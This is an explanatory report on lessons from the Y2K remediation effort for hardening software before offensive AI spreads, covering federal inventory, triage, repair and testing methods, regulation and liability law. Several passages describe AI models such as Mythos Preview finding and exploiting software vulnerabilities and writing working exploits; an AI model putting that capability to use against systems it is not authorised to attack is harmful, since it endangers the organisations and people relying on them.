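# Lessons from Y2K for hardening software before offensive AI is widely available

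## What was the Y2K problem, and why is AI hacking compared with it?

The Y2K problem was a fault in software and devices that stored years as two digits and so could not tell 2000 from 1900. Y2K is short for "Year 2000", and many people called the fault the millennium bug. Governments and companies spent years finding and repairing it before 1 January 2000, and few major errors occurred then. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds security flaws in software and writes working attacks on them. Within days, people who work in technology were comparing the task of repairing such flaws with Y2K, the last time organisations all over the world had to repair their software at once.

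### The comparison in 2026

Rich Mogull, chief analyst at the industry body Cloud Security Alliance, wrote in *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here* (8 April 2026) that AI hacking had reached a "Y2K-level moment". He thought Y2K went well because people treated it as a systemic problem with a hard deadline and put national resources behind it. He wanted the same for AI hacking, and wrote that leaving every organisation to fend for itself "is not a plan". But he also warned against waiting for governments, since events would move too quickly for them. This fits poorly with his comparison, because he partly credits national resources for the success of Y2K.

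Two days later, the technologist and blogger Anil Dash (2026) wrote in *Y2K 2.0* that every organisation again has to update its systems at once, but this time nobody knows which systems have the fault, and "we don't know what date the new millennium starts". He attributed the exposure to how people now write software. Developers start with shared code from the internet and assume somebody else has checked it, so one flaw in a popular component ends up in many products. Attackers can search the same code with the same AI models. Security specialists used to handle a big flaw by repairing the most important systems first and then telling the public, but Dash doubted that this routine could continue if such flaws turned up every few hours. Without a list of affected systems, he proposed assuming that every substantial body of code now in use is exploitable, and asking whether each device needs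 to be online at all.

In *Every Day is Y2K*, Jonathan Blessing argued that AI hacking has no deadline, not even an unknown one. As the BBC's Y2K coordinator for the Americas, he had spent months preparing systems for a single night. With AI, he wrote, "There will be no midnight." Each new model will find flaws that the previous one missed, so repairs will never be finished. Dash expected a long and disruptive period, but he could hope that it would end and leave safer habits behind. An organisation that agrees with Dash can hire contractors and borrow staff for a temporary campaign, as many did in the 1990s, whereas one that agrees with Blessing needs a permanent budget.

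Events since then have given Blessing's claim some support. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reported that the number of software flaws publicly disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025, and that Bank of America had brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos found. *Behind the Curtain — AI 2027* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that AI's boosters and its fiercest critics agree that cyber disruptions will become a way of life. Hendrix and Faler also listed a contrary sign. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux operating system, saw signs in early November that the number of AI-prompted patches had peaked. But a peak in one project's patches is weak evidence about the next model, which is the subject of Blessing's claim.

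Other writers use Y2K to mean a false alarm. Peggy Noonan, in *AI Is the Y2K Crisis, Only This Time It’s Real*, a column from the week after OpenAI fired and rehired its chief executive Sam Altman, urged readers to concentrate "as if this is Y2K, only real", which assumes the original was not real. Egberto Willies (2026), in *The AI Scare Is Y2K on Steroids*, argues that the bug was real but fear drove a spending frenzy, and that corporations are now profiting from anxiety about AI in the same way. The same day, David Strom (2026), in *Just Because the AI Doomerism Is Overhyped*, put Y2K in a headline as one of three past scares that AI doom supposedly combines. But Strom is criticizing talk of machines wiping out humanity, and he counts cyberattacks among the dangers that remain without the hype. Willies is also writing about AI panic in general, and neither column gives a reason to think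 that the software flaws are harmless.

The technology firm Resillion made a more careful comparison on its blog, likening Mythos to Y2K while insisting that the risk was serious. In its view, people were tempted in both cases to respond to noise and fear rather than evidence. Lindsey Cerkovnik, then a branch chief at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, had a related worry about words such as "vulnpocalypse", one of at least 25 names that Hendrix and Faler found for the flood of flaws. She said that a non-serious name makes it harder to act on a serious threat.

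### Why two digits, and what went wrong

Programmers began writing years with two digits to save money. *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, puts the price of memory in the IBM 7094, a computer of the early 1960s, at about $1 per byte, and one byte holds one digit. By the committee's inquiry in the late 1990s, $1 bought about a million bytes. Programmers also entered data on punched cards with 80 columns, one character to a column. Leaving out the "19" saved two columns per date, so a record with four dates freed a tenth of the card.

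Programmers knew about the defect but did not expect software from the 1960s and 1970s to still be running in 2000. Alan Greenspan, chairman of the US Federal Reserve, admitted in 1998 that he had written programs with two-digit years, had been proud of the space he saved, and had never imagined that they would last more than a few years. Programmers kept using two digits after memory became cheap because new programs had to exchange data with old ones. A new program could have stored four digits and converted dates when exchanging data, but this made it more complicated and more expensive.

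A program with the Y2K fault might calculate a person's age by subtracting the last two digits of the birth year from the last two digits of the current year. For someone born in 1965, it computes 99 − 65 = 34 in 1999, which is right. In 2000 it computes 00 − 65 = −65, when the correct answer is 35. The effect depends on the rest of the program. If the space reserved for an age has no room for a minus sign, the result becomes 65, and the program treats a 35-year-old as having reached pension age.

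The Senate committee wrote that a faulty program could calculate the seven years from 1 July 1998 to 1 July 2005 as either 93 years or −7. Subtracting the two-digit years gives 05 − 98 = −93, which becomes 93 if the program drops the minus sign. Two-digit subtraction does not produce −7. To get that result, a program would have to use the correct centuries but subtract the dates in the wrong order (1998 − 2005).

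A wrong number of this kind causes harm when another part of the program acts on it. Suppose a pension system pays everyone aged 65 or over. A woman born in 1930 turns 70 in 2000, the program computes 00 − 30 = −30, and her payments stop. The program hasn't crashed, and it may show no error message. Credit cards had a similar problem years before 2000. A card valid until 2000 carried the expiry year 00, and the machines rejected it as almost a century out of date. In 1997 such cards repeatedly crashed the ten cash registers of one grocer, who brought the first lawsuit over Y2K.

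Sorting goes wrong for the same reason. A program that sorts the years 1998 to 2001 by their last two digits puts them in the order 00, 01, 98, 99. A routine that deletes the oldest records to make room would then delete the newest.

The date error can make a safety check miss a real problem or raise a false alarm. For example, a controller might stop a machine when more than one year has passed since its last inspection. If that inspection was in 1999, the controller computes 00 − 99 = −99 in 2000. The result will stay below one for decades, so the machine keeps running however overdue its inspection becomes. If the program drops the minus sign, the inspection appears to be 99 years old, and the controller stops the machine even if nothing is wrong with it.

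Some date faults hardly mattered. For example, some web pages showed the first day of 2000 as "1/1/19100" because the software counted years from 1900 and printed "19" in front of the resulting 100. But nobody could tell from outside which faults were trivial. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem described effects ranging from a complete halt, to obviously wrong output, to bad data that went unnoticed until users had a backlog of errors to correct.

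The committee divided the affected equipment into business systems, such as those for accounts, payments and stock, and embedded systems, which are computer chips and their programs built into equipment such as pumps, lifts and medical devices. Faults in business systems threatened an organisation's control of its own affairs, while faults in embedded systems could threaten health and safety. By the time of the report, people had already found embedded-system faults in medical treatment devices, water and electricity control systems, airport runway lighting and building security. The world had an estimated 36 million programs in more than 500 programming languages, so no single tool could repair them all, and organisations had to choose among several repair methods.

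Blessing's single night is a simplification, because Y2K problems were spread over years. Cap Gemini, a consulting firm, reported that 7% of 128 large American companies had already had Y2K problems by December 1997, and 37% by March 1998. Gartner, a research firm, expected problems to peak some time after 1 January 2000 and tail off over three to five years. The real advantage in the 1990s was that people could work out in advance when each program would first have to handle dates after 1999. Software for thirty-year mortgages had to do so in 1970, while a simple payroll program might not have to until January 2000.

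### From the first warnings to government action

The American computer scientist Bob Bemer is the first person known to have raised the problem publicly. He noticed it in 1958 while working on software for family trees, and spent the next twenty years trying to interest programmers, IBM, the US government and the International Organization for Standardization, without success. Jerome and Marilyn Murray published a book on the problem, *Computers in Crisis*, in 1984. Stockbrokers acted earlier than most, in the 1980s, because they dealt in bonds that matured after 2000. By 1987 the New York Stock Exchange had reportedly spent more than $20 million and hired 100 programmers to fix the problem.

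The best-known warning came from Peter de Jager, a Canadian computer engineer. He had noticed the two-digit years on his first day as an operator at IBM in 1977, but his managers told him to relax because the trouble was 23 years away. In September 1993 he published "Doomsday 2000", a three-page article in the trade paper *Computerworld*, and in 1996 he testified before the US Congress and the Canadian parliament. Most programmers and managers did not begin to take the problem seriously until the mid-1990s, and they left much of the repair to the last few years of the decade.

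The US federal government took its main Y2K measures in 1998. President Bill Clinton created a Council on Year 2000 Conversion in February, and the Senate set up its special committee that spring. On 19 October Clinton signed the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act, which encouraged organisations to share information about their date problems and solutions. The Act came forty years after Bemer noticed the fault and just over fourteen months before the deadline.

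### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

AI hacking concerns a different sort of fault, called a vulnerability, which is a flaw that an attacker can use to make software do something its owner does not want. An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability in an attack, and a patch is a change to software that removes a fault or vulnerability. Offensive AI means AI systems that can find vulnerabilities, write exploits or carry out intrusions with little human help. Hardening means making systems harder to attack beforehand, by patching, replacing, isolating or removing them.

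*The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a case from October 2026 in which researchers using the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol found a critical vulnerability in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. An exploit would let an attacker take control of the computer behind any site with an unpatched version. The plan was to release the patch before announcing the flaw, which is called coordinated disclosure. The agreed period of secrecy, called an embargo, was broken more than six hours early. Dan Lorenc, who had decided to ship repaired versions ahead of time, explained that he first heard on a Friday that something was coming in PHP, and that his team independently found the same flaw that night. Attackers may be able to find a flaw as quickly from a similar hint.

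In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview showed how far AI had advanced at finding software flaws. According to Mogull's summary of Anthropic's tests, it found and exploited previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser it was tested on, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a system known for its security. It produced 181 working exploits in a test on the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, compared with two in several hundred attempts by an earlier Anthropic model. However, several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, produced no exploit that worked remotely.

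Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic at first gave the model only to selected companies and maintainers of shared code, so that they could repair their software before others had the same ability. Mogull objected that a repair does not protect an organisation that has not installed it. Tens of thousands of organisations cannot patch quickly, cannot patch at all, or do not know what software they run. David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, gave Fortune (2026) much the same reason for his scepticism. He said finding vulnerabilities had never been the difficulty: "We actually have a pile of them that we just don't fix."

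In the 1990s, many organisations finally made a dull and expensive repair they had been putting off. The comparison with Y2K raises two practical questions for the defence against AI hacking: how to organise work of that kind again, and how anyone would know afterwards that it had been worth doing. Dash credits the quiet of January 2000 to capable technical experts, while Noonan takes it as a sign that the crisis was never real.

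## How did organisations find and fix their date faults?

Y2K remediation meant finding, repairing or replacing, and testing every system that might mishandle dates. US federal agencies did this in five phases: awareness, assessment, renovation, validation and implementation. These phases were set out in *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1997) by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. GAO did not consider the repair technically difficult, but the amount of work was enormous. Many federal systems were 20 to 25 years old, poorly documented and written in obsolete programming languages, and one system could contain hundreds of programs.

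GAO wanted agencies to finish renovation by mid-1998, which would leave about eighteen months for testing and installation. By the end of August 1997, only half of the 24 largest agencies had completed their assessment. The other 12 accounted for about 70% of the estimated federal cost.

In the awareness phase, an agency wrote a short account of what Y2K could do to its work, its executives issued a policy directive, and a newly appointed programme manager set up an office. GAO thought that without formal support from the top, computing staff might not get enough money or cooperation from other departments. The Federal Aviation Administration, which runs air traffic control, skipped this step and in January 1998 still had no central Y2K management, overall strategy or schedule. It then created a strong programme office, and by September 1999 GAO judged its progress excellent.

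### Inventory and triage

The assessment phase mainly produced an inventory, a complete list of an organisation's systems, their owners, and what they depend on. GAO asked agencies to record which business process each system served, what hardware, languages and database software it used, and which systems inside and outside the agency it exchanged data with. Agencies also had to check whether they still had adequate documentation and the source code, the version of a program that people write and edit. Without source code, an agency usually had to replace a system because nobody could repair it. The list of data exchanges showed whom to warn before changing a date format. GAO also wanted agencies to check equipment outside the computing department, including telephone switches and the equipment that runs buildings.

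Hardly any organisation started with a complete list of its systems. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000) reports that the head of the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion said no federal agency had a complete inventory of its information technology before Y2K. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) reports that many private firms and public agencies discovered that their inventories were inaccurate or did not exist. Many organisations that kept their old systems documented them for the first time. Some of this work was useful afterwards. The Department of Housing and Urban Development, for example, reused its map of systems and outside partners in several later projects.

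GAO expected that agencies might lack the time or staff to repair everything, so it told them to sort their systems into three groups. It said they must repair or replace mission-critical systems, whose failure would stop an organisation from doing its essential work. They should also repair systems that supported important functions, but could leave marginal ones until later. Within each group, agencies ranked systems by how much damage a failure would do and when it would probably occur.

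How systems were sorted depended on what people counted as essential. Government Executive (1998) reported that six parts of the Defense Department had classified all their systems as mission-critical, while three others had classified less than 10% of theirs that way. The department later used a more objective method called thin line analysis. Staff traced the path that information took during each primary mission and tested every system on that path. Other people can check a traced path more easily than a manager's opinion of what matters.

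### What the 99.9% measured

The government measured its progress by the share of mission-critical systems that were compliant, meaning they handled dates correctly before and after the start of 2000, including that year's leap day. Agencies reported this share every quarter to the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). It rose from 21% in May 1997 to 99.9% in December 1999, but the number of systems counted also changed.

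Government Executive's *Year 2000 Fix on Schedule* (1997) gave the first count of critical systems as 7,649. Three months later the compliant share had dropped to 19%, according to Route Fifty's *OMB cracks 2000 whip, might suspend IT funds* (1997). The share fell because agencies had added 913 systems to the list, while the number of compliant systems had hardly changed. A White House report on the next quarter listed 8,589 systems, and after that the list shrank. OMB's *5th Quarterly Report* (1998) attributed one drop of 514 systems to senior managers re-evaluating what was critical. OMB's *11th Quarterly Report* (1999) gave the last count before the rollover.

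| Date | Mission-critical systems | Compliant | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1997 | 7,649 | about 1,600 | 21% | Government Executive |
| August 1997 | 8,562 | about 1,600 | 19% | Route Fifty |
| November 1997 | 8,589 | 2,296 | 27% | White House |
| May 1998 | 7,336 | 2,914 | 40% | GAO |
| August 1998 | 7,343 | about 3,700 | 50% | White House |
| December 1999 | 6,175 | 6,167 | 99.9% | OMB |

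A shorter list raises the percentage of compliant systems even if nobody repairs anything. Between February and May 1998, the percentage rose from 35% to 40% while the list shrank from 7,850 systems to 7,336. The 2,914 systems that were compliant in May would have been 37% of the February list, so about half of that quarter's improvement came from the shorter list. The effect was larger at the Defense Department. Its count of critical systems that needed fixing fell by 780 between August 1997 and February 1998, and Government Executive found that the whole drop came from reclassification. A congressional staff member who oversaw the work called such changes "a bit suspicious".

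The effect on the final result is smaller. Dividing the 6,167 compliant systems of December 1999 by the 8,589 systems listed in November 1997 gives only 72%, but this understates the repairs, because agencies retired some of the missing systems and later repaired many of the others. By December 1999 they had also finished over 97% of the systems they considered non-critical. The number of compliant critical systems almost quadrupled in two and a half years, and reclassification could not have produced that increase. Even so, a "system" had no standard size. The first count left out 29,139 software modules that the Social Security Administration had reported, according to The IT Law Wiki.

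### Ways to repair a date

In August 1997 agencies planned to repair 62% of their critical systems, replace 13% and retire 5%; most of the rest were already compliant. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem listed several repair methods in an appendix to its first report.

The most direct fix was to expand the year to four digits. The program then subtracts 1965 from 2000 and gets 35, and the fix lasts for a very long time. But every stored date needs two more digits. In a file where each item has a fixed position, this shifts everything after the date by two places, so every program that reads the file has to change too.

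Windowing changes how a program interprets two-digit years but leaves the stored data alone. The programmer chooses a pivot year, and the program places two-digit years below it in the 2000s and the rest in the 1900s. With a pivot of 30, the program reads 29 as 2029 and 31 as 1931. In 2000, it calculates the right age for someone born in 1965, since it reads 00 as 2000 and 65 as 1965. However, the window covers only 1930 to 2029. If a pensioner was born in 1925, the program reads the birth year as 2025 and calculates an age of −25 in 2000. In 2030, it will also read the current year as 1930.

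Windowing could also create faults between systems that each worked well alone. Suppose an insurer uses a pivot of 30 and its bank uses 50. The insurer sends a customer's birth year, 1935, as 35, and the bank's program reads it as 2035. The bank sends the final year of a mortgage, 2040, as 40, and the insurer's program reads it as 1940. The two systems interpret only the years 30 to 49 differently, so a trial exchange with dates close to 2000 would not reveal the fault. In February 2000, the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem still listed mismatched pivots among possible future problems. Organisations could prevent these faults by agreeing on a pivot or exchanging four-digit years. Otherwise they needed what GAO called a bridge, a small program that converts dates as they pass between systems.

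Another method relied on the calendar normally repeating every 28 years. The year 2000 had the same weekdays as 1972, and both were leap years. A program could subtract 28 from every incoming year and add 28 to every outgoing year. In 2000, it would treat the current year as 1972 and a birth year of 1965 as 1937, which still gives the correct age of 35. Many organisations simply turned back the computer's clock. This is risky if the stored dates aren't changed too. With the clock at 1972 and a stored birth year of 65, the program would calculate the same person's age as seven. The Senate committee wrote that most repairs outside the United States were temporary clock rollbacks, which allowed a claim of compliance for a while but left the fault in place.

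Replacing a system avoided this patching and gave the organisation a newer one, but the replacement could be late. GAO warned in 1997 that some replacements might not be ready for testing until late 1999, which would leave little time to repair the old systems instead.

### Testing and independent checks

In 1997, GAO expected validation, the testing phase, to take agencies more than a year and use more than half of their Y2K resources and budget. This forecast is weak evidence of what agencies actually spent, but later progress figures fit its claim about time. OMB (1999) reported that 90% of critical systems under repair had finished renovation by November 1998, but only 60% had finished validation and 52% were back in service. By February 1999, these figures had risen to 96%, 87% and 76%.

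Testing took so long partly because a repair can introduce new errors. Agencies had to check that the repaired system handled dates after 1999 and still did everything it had done before. In the approach GAO took from IBM, testers began with single programs, moved on to groups of related programs and then the entire system, and finally ran the system with real operational data. GAO recommended a separate test facility with copies of the databases, because setting a live system's clock forward to 2000 might corrupt the records the agency was using.

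These tests could still miss a fault like the one between the insurer and the bank. End-to-end testing follows a piece of work through all the systems that handle it. Joel Willemssen (1999), testifying to Congress for GAO in *Year 2000 Computing Crisis*, said its purpose was to check that related systems work together as intended under operational conditions. For a pension, this means following the payment from the agency that calculates it to the bank that receives it. The Defense Department alone reported 31 major end-to-end tests, along with 36 operational evaluations and 56 large tests of connected systems.

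Managers also needed somebody other than the repair team to check the results. A Department of Commerce (1999) review noted that the department had reported 367 of its 458 critical systems as compliant, although until recently it had not verified its bureaus' figures. The problem was worse at Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people. The health department had reported 54 systems run by outside contractors as compliant at the end of 1998, but an independent reviewer found serious problems, and Willemssen told Congress that none of the 54 was ready. These systems were essential for processing Medicare claims, but they made up less than 1% of the government's critical systems, so the correction would barely have changed the overall compliance rate.

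In the implementation phase, agencies put the repaired systems back into service. They could not do this all at once, so repaired and unrepaired systems had to work side by side for a time. GAO suggested running the old and new versions in parallel where the risk was high. It estimated that formal testing finds 80–90% of software errors and that the rest appear only in use, so it wanted the final tests finished by autumn 1999 to leave some months for correcting errors the tests had missed.

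### Plans for failure

Since some errors would remain, agencies also wrote contingency plans for keeping services running when their computers failed. GAO wanted a plan for every essential function, even where the agency did not own the systems involved, because an office with perfect software still cannot pay anyone if the power fails or a bank's computer rejects the payment. By February 1999 the large agencies had listed more than 400 essential functions. Nextgov's *OMB stresses Y2K contingencies* (1999) reported that once agencies had completed 93% of their critical systems, OMB focused on the few late systems and the contingency plans.

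According to OMB, an agency's plan ranked its functions, set out what would trigger the plan, and described how staff would work around a failure. A separate "day one" plan for the days around 1 January covered matters such as data backups and which staff would be on site. Some agencies decided to switch off their servers before midnight and restart them afterwards, while others left them running.

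At the Energy Department's Oak Ridge facility, the repair team missed a mismatch within a system that tracks nuclear material. After the rollover, one part of the system began to write the year in file names with four digits, while the software that transferred the files expected two. A test transfer failed, so staff followed their contingency plan and moved the data on magnetic tape. They corrected the fault soon afterwards.

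### Social Security, an early starter

The Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits, recognised the problem in 1989. It had 308 mission-critical applications and more than 35 million lines of code that its own staff had written. By May 1997, 71% of its systems needed no further repairs, compared with 21% for the government as a whole. One of its officials led the federal committee that helped other agencies with Y2K.

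GAO's *Social Security Administration* (2000) reports that auditors found three serious gaps in the agency's preparations in 1997. The agency relied on 54 state offices to help decide disability claims, and their systems might not be ready. Its data exchanges with outside organisations were also at risk, and it had no contingency plans. The first two gaps involved other organisations' systems, which the agency could not fix by starting early on its own code.

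To address the gaps, the agency then worked with the Treasury and the Federal Reserve to test electronic benefit payments to banks, and arranged for the Postal Service to deliver paper cheques. Selected field offices rehearsed processing claims on paper forms. In September 1999 staff simulated telephone, power and water failures and revised their plans based on what went wrong.

The agency used a tool to search for date errors in applications that it had already repaired and certified. By July 1999 the tool had covered about 92% of the 284 applications it could check, and had found more than 1,500 errors. Only about 44 applications had by then been corrected, recertified and returned to service. The agency finished the corrections by December. It also banned optional software changes from September 1999 to March 2000, because any change could introduce another date error. Over the rollover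 weekend it found three minor faults, two in email and one in the year printed on some reports, none of which affected payments. The agency had been working on its date faults for ten years and was widely regarded as the best in government at it, so the errors in its certified software are strong evidence for checking finished work a second time.

### Embedded systems

The methods above only work if someone can read and change the program, which was often impossible with embedded systems. According to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, the electricity industry found these systems hard to check because manufacturers produced chips in bulk without knowing what buyers would use them for, and one circuit board could hold 20 to 50 chips from different makers. Two devices with the same name, model number and year could contain different chips, so a successful test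 of one did not show that the other would work.

Owners depended heavily on information from manufacturers, who were slow to give it. In January 1998 the health department wrote to over 16,000 makers of medical and laboratory equipment. By 1 May it had about 1,600 replies, many of them from companies that made nothing electronic. Results for building equipment were more encouraging. A government website listed over 6,000 products, such as lifts and heating controls, and only 5% were non-compliant. Some of those had faults no more serious than printing "1900" on a report.

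In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters expected 2–3% of embedded chips to fail. After tests in the last quarter of 1999, the forecast fell to 0.001%. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem gave both figures in a single sentence and did not name the tests, so the exact number deserves little trust. Still, a drop by a factor of at least 2,000 suggests that the early forecasts were badly wrong. The new forecast came too late to spare most owners the inspections.

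## What made organisations do the work?

Few organisations began as early as the Social Security Administration. Many waited until a budget office, a regulator or a large customer started asking about their progress. Two Acts of Congress limited companies' legal liability over Y2K, but neither ordered them to repair their systems. The effect of any one kind of pressure is hard to measure because all of them grew as 2000 approached, along with fear of the deadline itself. The best evidence comes from cases where organisations changed their plans soon after a particular kind of pressure was applied, or ignored it.

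### Reports, grades and emergency money

The federal government could give orders to its own agencies, but it started slowly. Representative Stephen Horn's House subcommittee held the first congressional hearing on Y2K in April 1996, and later graded agencies on regular report cards. OMB's quarterly reports began on 15 May 1997, and by December 1999 they also covered small and independent agencies. In February 1998 President Clinton told agency heads to give the problem their highest priority. John Koskinen, the chairman of Clinton's new Council on Year 2000 Conversion, held monthly meetings with senior managers of agencies that were falling behind. OMB also brought forward its deadline for returning repaired systems to service, from November to March 1999.

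The Energy Department told GAO that highly visible measures such as Horn's report cards got the attention of senior managers and motivated them. An agency has some reason to flatter the people who oversee it, and GAO did not check the agencies' accounts. The compliance figures only weakly support the claim. The number of compliant critical systems hardly changed in the first three months of reporting, then more than doubled in the following year. Repairs take time, so we would expect this delay if reporting worked, but also if agencies were finishing projects they had already begun.

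Congress added $3.35 billion of emergency money in 1998, $1.1 billion for the Defense Department and the rest for civilian agencies. GAO reported that OMB released the first civilian money in November 1998 and the first defence money in March 1999. Half of the government's critical systems were already compliant by August 1998, so the emergency money cannot be why agencies started the work. It could well have helped them finish, since it equalled nearly two-fifths of the $8.7 billion that the large agencies expected to spend in total.

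It is harder to say what this money bought. Nine of the 24 largest agencies had not kept separate records of their actual Y2K costs from 1996 to 1998, and the Interior Department said nobody had required it to. OMB classed about $144 million of the emergency spending at the Treasury and Transportation departments as unrelated to Y2K. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem thought the President's Council might have judged funding requests better than OMB, because the Council was more involved in the repairs.

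Agencies also needed people to do the work. The government let them rehire retired staff without the usual cut in salary or pension. It also let them pay programmers allowances of up to 10% of salary, or 25% with special approval, to keep them from leaving. The Treasury said the tax service overcame its staff shortage largely through such incentives.

### Regulators that already had power

Bank regulators already sent examiners into banks and could order a bank to correct unsafe practices, so they did not need a new law to ask about Y2K, but some needed prompting. In February and April 1997, Senators Alfonse D'Amato and Robert Bennett asked six financial regulators what they were doing. Shortly afterwards, a joint council of the bank and credit union regulators issued guidelines for banks and their examiners. According to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, some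 regulators' replies showed little more than a general awareness of the problem, and many pointed to the council's guidelines without describing their own progress. Bennett held a hearing in July 1997, the first of nine on the financial sector. The order of events suggests that the senators prompted the regulators to act, but it does not show how much the examiners then changed what banks did.

Regulators did not always use their powers early. LegiStorm lists a GAO report on Y2K from 20 December 1999 titled *Insurance Regulators Have Accelerated Oversight, but Some Gaps Remain*.

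The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had less power over most companies. It could make a listed company tell investors about a serious risk, but could not make the company repair its computers. In November 1997 Bennett introduced a bill that would have forced the SEC to demand more disclosure about Y2K, and the SEC increased its efforts while the bill was pending. Companies' disclosures in March 1998 were still poor. Some companies left Y2K out because they considered it no material threat to their business. Others told Senate staff privately that they would rather pay an SEC fine than see their share price fall. After another hearing in June, the SEC issued more detailed guidance.

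The SEC also required broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves, to report on their readiness. The Senate committee credits the SEC with acting against firms that did not. This rule is easier to enforce than the one for listed companies, because a missing report is a plain violation and the SEC doesn't have to argue about how serious a company's Y2K risk was to show that it said too little.

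The committee judged top-down regulation impractical outside industries that were already highly regulated, such as finance. Its example of an unsuitable industry was small chemical producers. To regulate them, the government would first have had to write standards, find the firms and train inspectors, and it had little time. The committee added that most information about compliance was out of date as soon as it was published. Bank examiners can cope with this because they regularly return to the same banks, which a new inspectorate that manages one visit per firm cannot do.

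### Why companies kept silent

A company that found a date fault in its product had good reasons to say nothing. Customers might sue over a published test result that proved wrong, or use a correct one as proof of a defect. Companies also worried that cooperating with competitors would break antitrust law, and some hoped to gain an advantage by keeping their knowledge to themselves. FindLaw's *Y2K Disclosures Can Be Protected from Suit* describes how businesses spent months asking each other whether they were compliant, while their lawyers worried that answering might create liability. FindLaw's *Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act Enacted* notes that buyers therefore struggled to get information from their vendors.

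In 1998, the U.S. Congress addressed these fears with the *Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act*. If a manufacturer published a written warning that one of its pumps would stop in 2000, and labelled it a "year 2000 readiness disclosure", a customer who sued generally could not use the document to prove that the pump was faulty. The customer needed other evidence, such as its own test.

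If the manufacturer wrongly announced that the pump would work, the customer had to prove that the statement was material and that the manufacturer knew it was false, meant to deceive, or recklessly disregarded its accuracy. The proof had to be "clear and convincing", a higher standard than in most civil cases. These requirements made manufacturers fairly safe from liability for honest mistakes.

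The Act also suspended antitrust law until July 2001 for cooperation that served only to prevent or repair Y2K failures. Competitors could share test results but still could not fix prices, divide up markets or organise boycotts. Federal agencies could ask companies for information on the terms that the agency would keep the answers from third parties unless the company agreed to release them, and that nobody could use them in a civil lawsuit.

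These protections applied to private lawsuits and did not limit regulators' powers. They also did not cover securities lawsuits over a company's SEC filings. A company could therefore speak more freely to its customers while remaining answerable for what it told investors in those filings.

The President's Council credited the Act with making more disclosure possible. Several large telephone companies offered to share information with smaller ones that contacted them, and leaders of the electricity industry held regional conferences where local distributors discussed embedded chips and testing. The president of a computer industry trade association said the Act had helped businesses work together. Neither the Council nor the association was neutral, since the White House had supported the Act and the association's members benefited from it. Companies might have become more open anyway as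 the deadline approached and their customers grew more insistent.

### The Y2K Act and the lawsuits that did not come

The next worry was lawsuits over system failures. *Y2K in the Courts* (1999), from the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, records a hearing that March on a feared "wave of litigation". Some legal experts thought lawsuits could cost $1 trillion, according to Nextgov's *GAO finds few Y2K-related lawsuits* (2000).

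The U.S. Congress' *Y2K Act* (1999), which Clinton signed on 20 July, made such lawsuits slower and less profitable. Before suing for damages, a customer had to send the company a written notice that described the defect and the remedy it wanted. The company had 30 days to answer. If it proposed a repair or offered to settle out of court, it got another 60 days to do so. If it did not answer, the customer could sue as soon as the 30 days were up.

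Outside contract disputes, the Act generally made each defendant pay only for its share of the fault. A supplier that was 20% responsible for a $1 million loss would normally owe $200,000. Under joint liability, which the Act kept for fraud and intentional harm, the customer could collect the full $1 million from that supplier. Firms with fewer than 50 full-time employees would pay punitive damages of at most $250,000 or three times the compensation, whichever was less, unless they had intended the harm. A class action over a defective product could go ahead only if the defect was material for most members of the class. These rules did not apply to claims for injury or death.

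The Act also denied compensation for losses that a customer could reasonably have avoided by using information it had or should have had. A factory that ignored a published warning about its pumps could lose part of its claim. This gave customers a reason to look for the disclosures that the 1998 Act encouraged.

The Y2K Act limited liability for Y2K failures, which could have either encouraged or discouraged repairs. Congress found that fear of lawsuits was keeping skilled people and businesses away from Y2K projects, and the limits might bring them back. But fear of lawsuits also gives manufacturers a reason to repair their products, and the Act weakened that reason. It became law just over five months before 2000, so neither effect had much time to change how much work organisations did.

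GAO's *Federal and State Court Cases That Invoked the Y2K Act* (2000) found 95 cases that raised Y2K issues. Plaintiffs had filed 53 of these too early for the Act to apply. A party invoked the Act in 18 of the other 42, and in 15 of those the defendant did so first. The parties mainly used it to argue about whether a state or federal court should hear the case (ten cases) or to challenge class actions (also ten). In six cases, a party invoked the provisions on settling disputes out of court. Lucent Technologies, a telephone equipment maker, was a defendant in four of the 18. Most plaintiffs wanted the manufacturer to pay for replacing or upgrading a system.

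The true number may be higher, because most courts did not track Y2K cases. GAO also had no data on how many customers sent notices and got a repair without suing, and the Act might have helped most in those cases. But there were few serious failures to sue over, which is a simpler explanation than the Act for why the expected trillion dollars of litigation did not happen.

### Customers, suppliers and insurers

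Many companies without a regulator had customers who could take their business elsewhere. A manufacturer might repair all its own computers and still have to stop production because a supplier had not repaired its own, so large companies had a reason to question the firms they depended on. *A Call for Action* (1998), a Canadian report, recommended that all trade partners make their action plans and progress reports available.

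Industries also checked each other's readiness. Telephone companies assessed the power industry, banks assessed the telephone companies, and power companies assessed both. Trade associations set standards and published results, and the Senate committee thought this gave organisations an incentive not to finish last. Multinational companies repaired their foreign sites and pushed local suppliers and utilities to prepare. The committee said forecasters had underestimated the multinationals' influence, and offered it as one of several possible explanations for why countries that started late had so few failures. But it inferred this from the outcome and did not measure how much work pressure from customers had caused.

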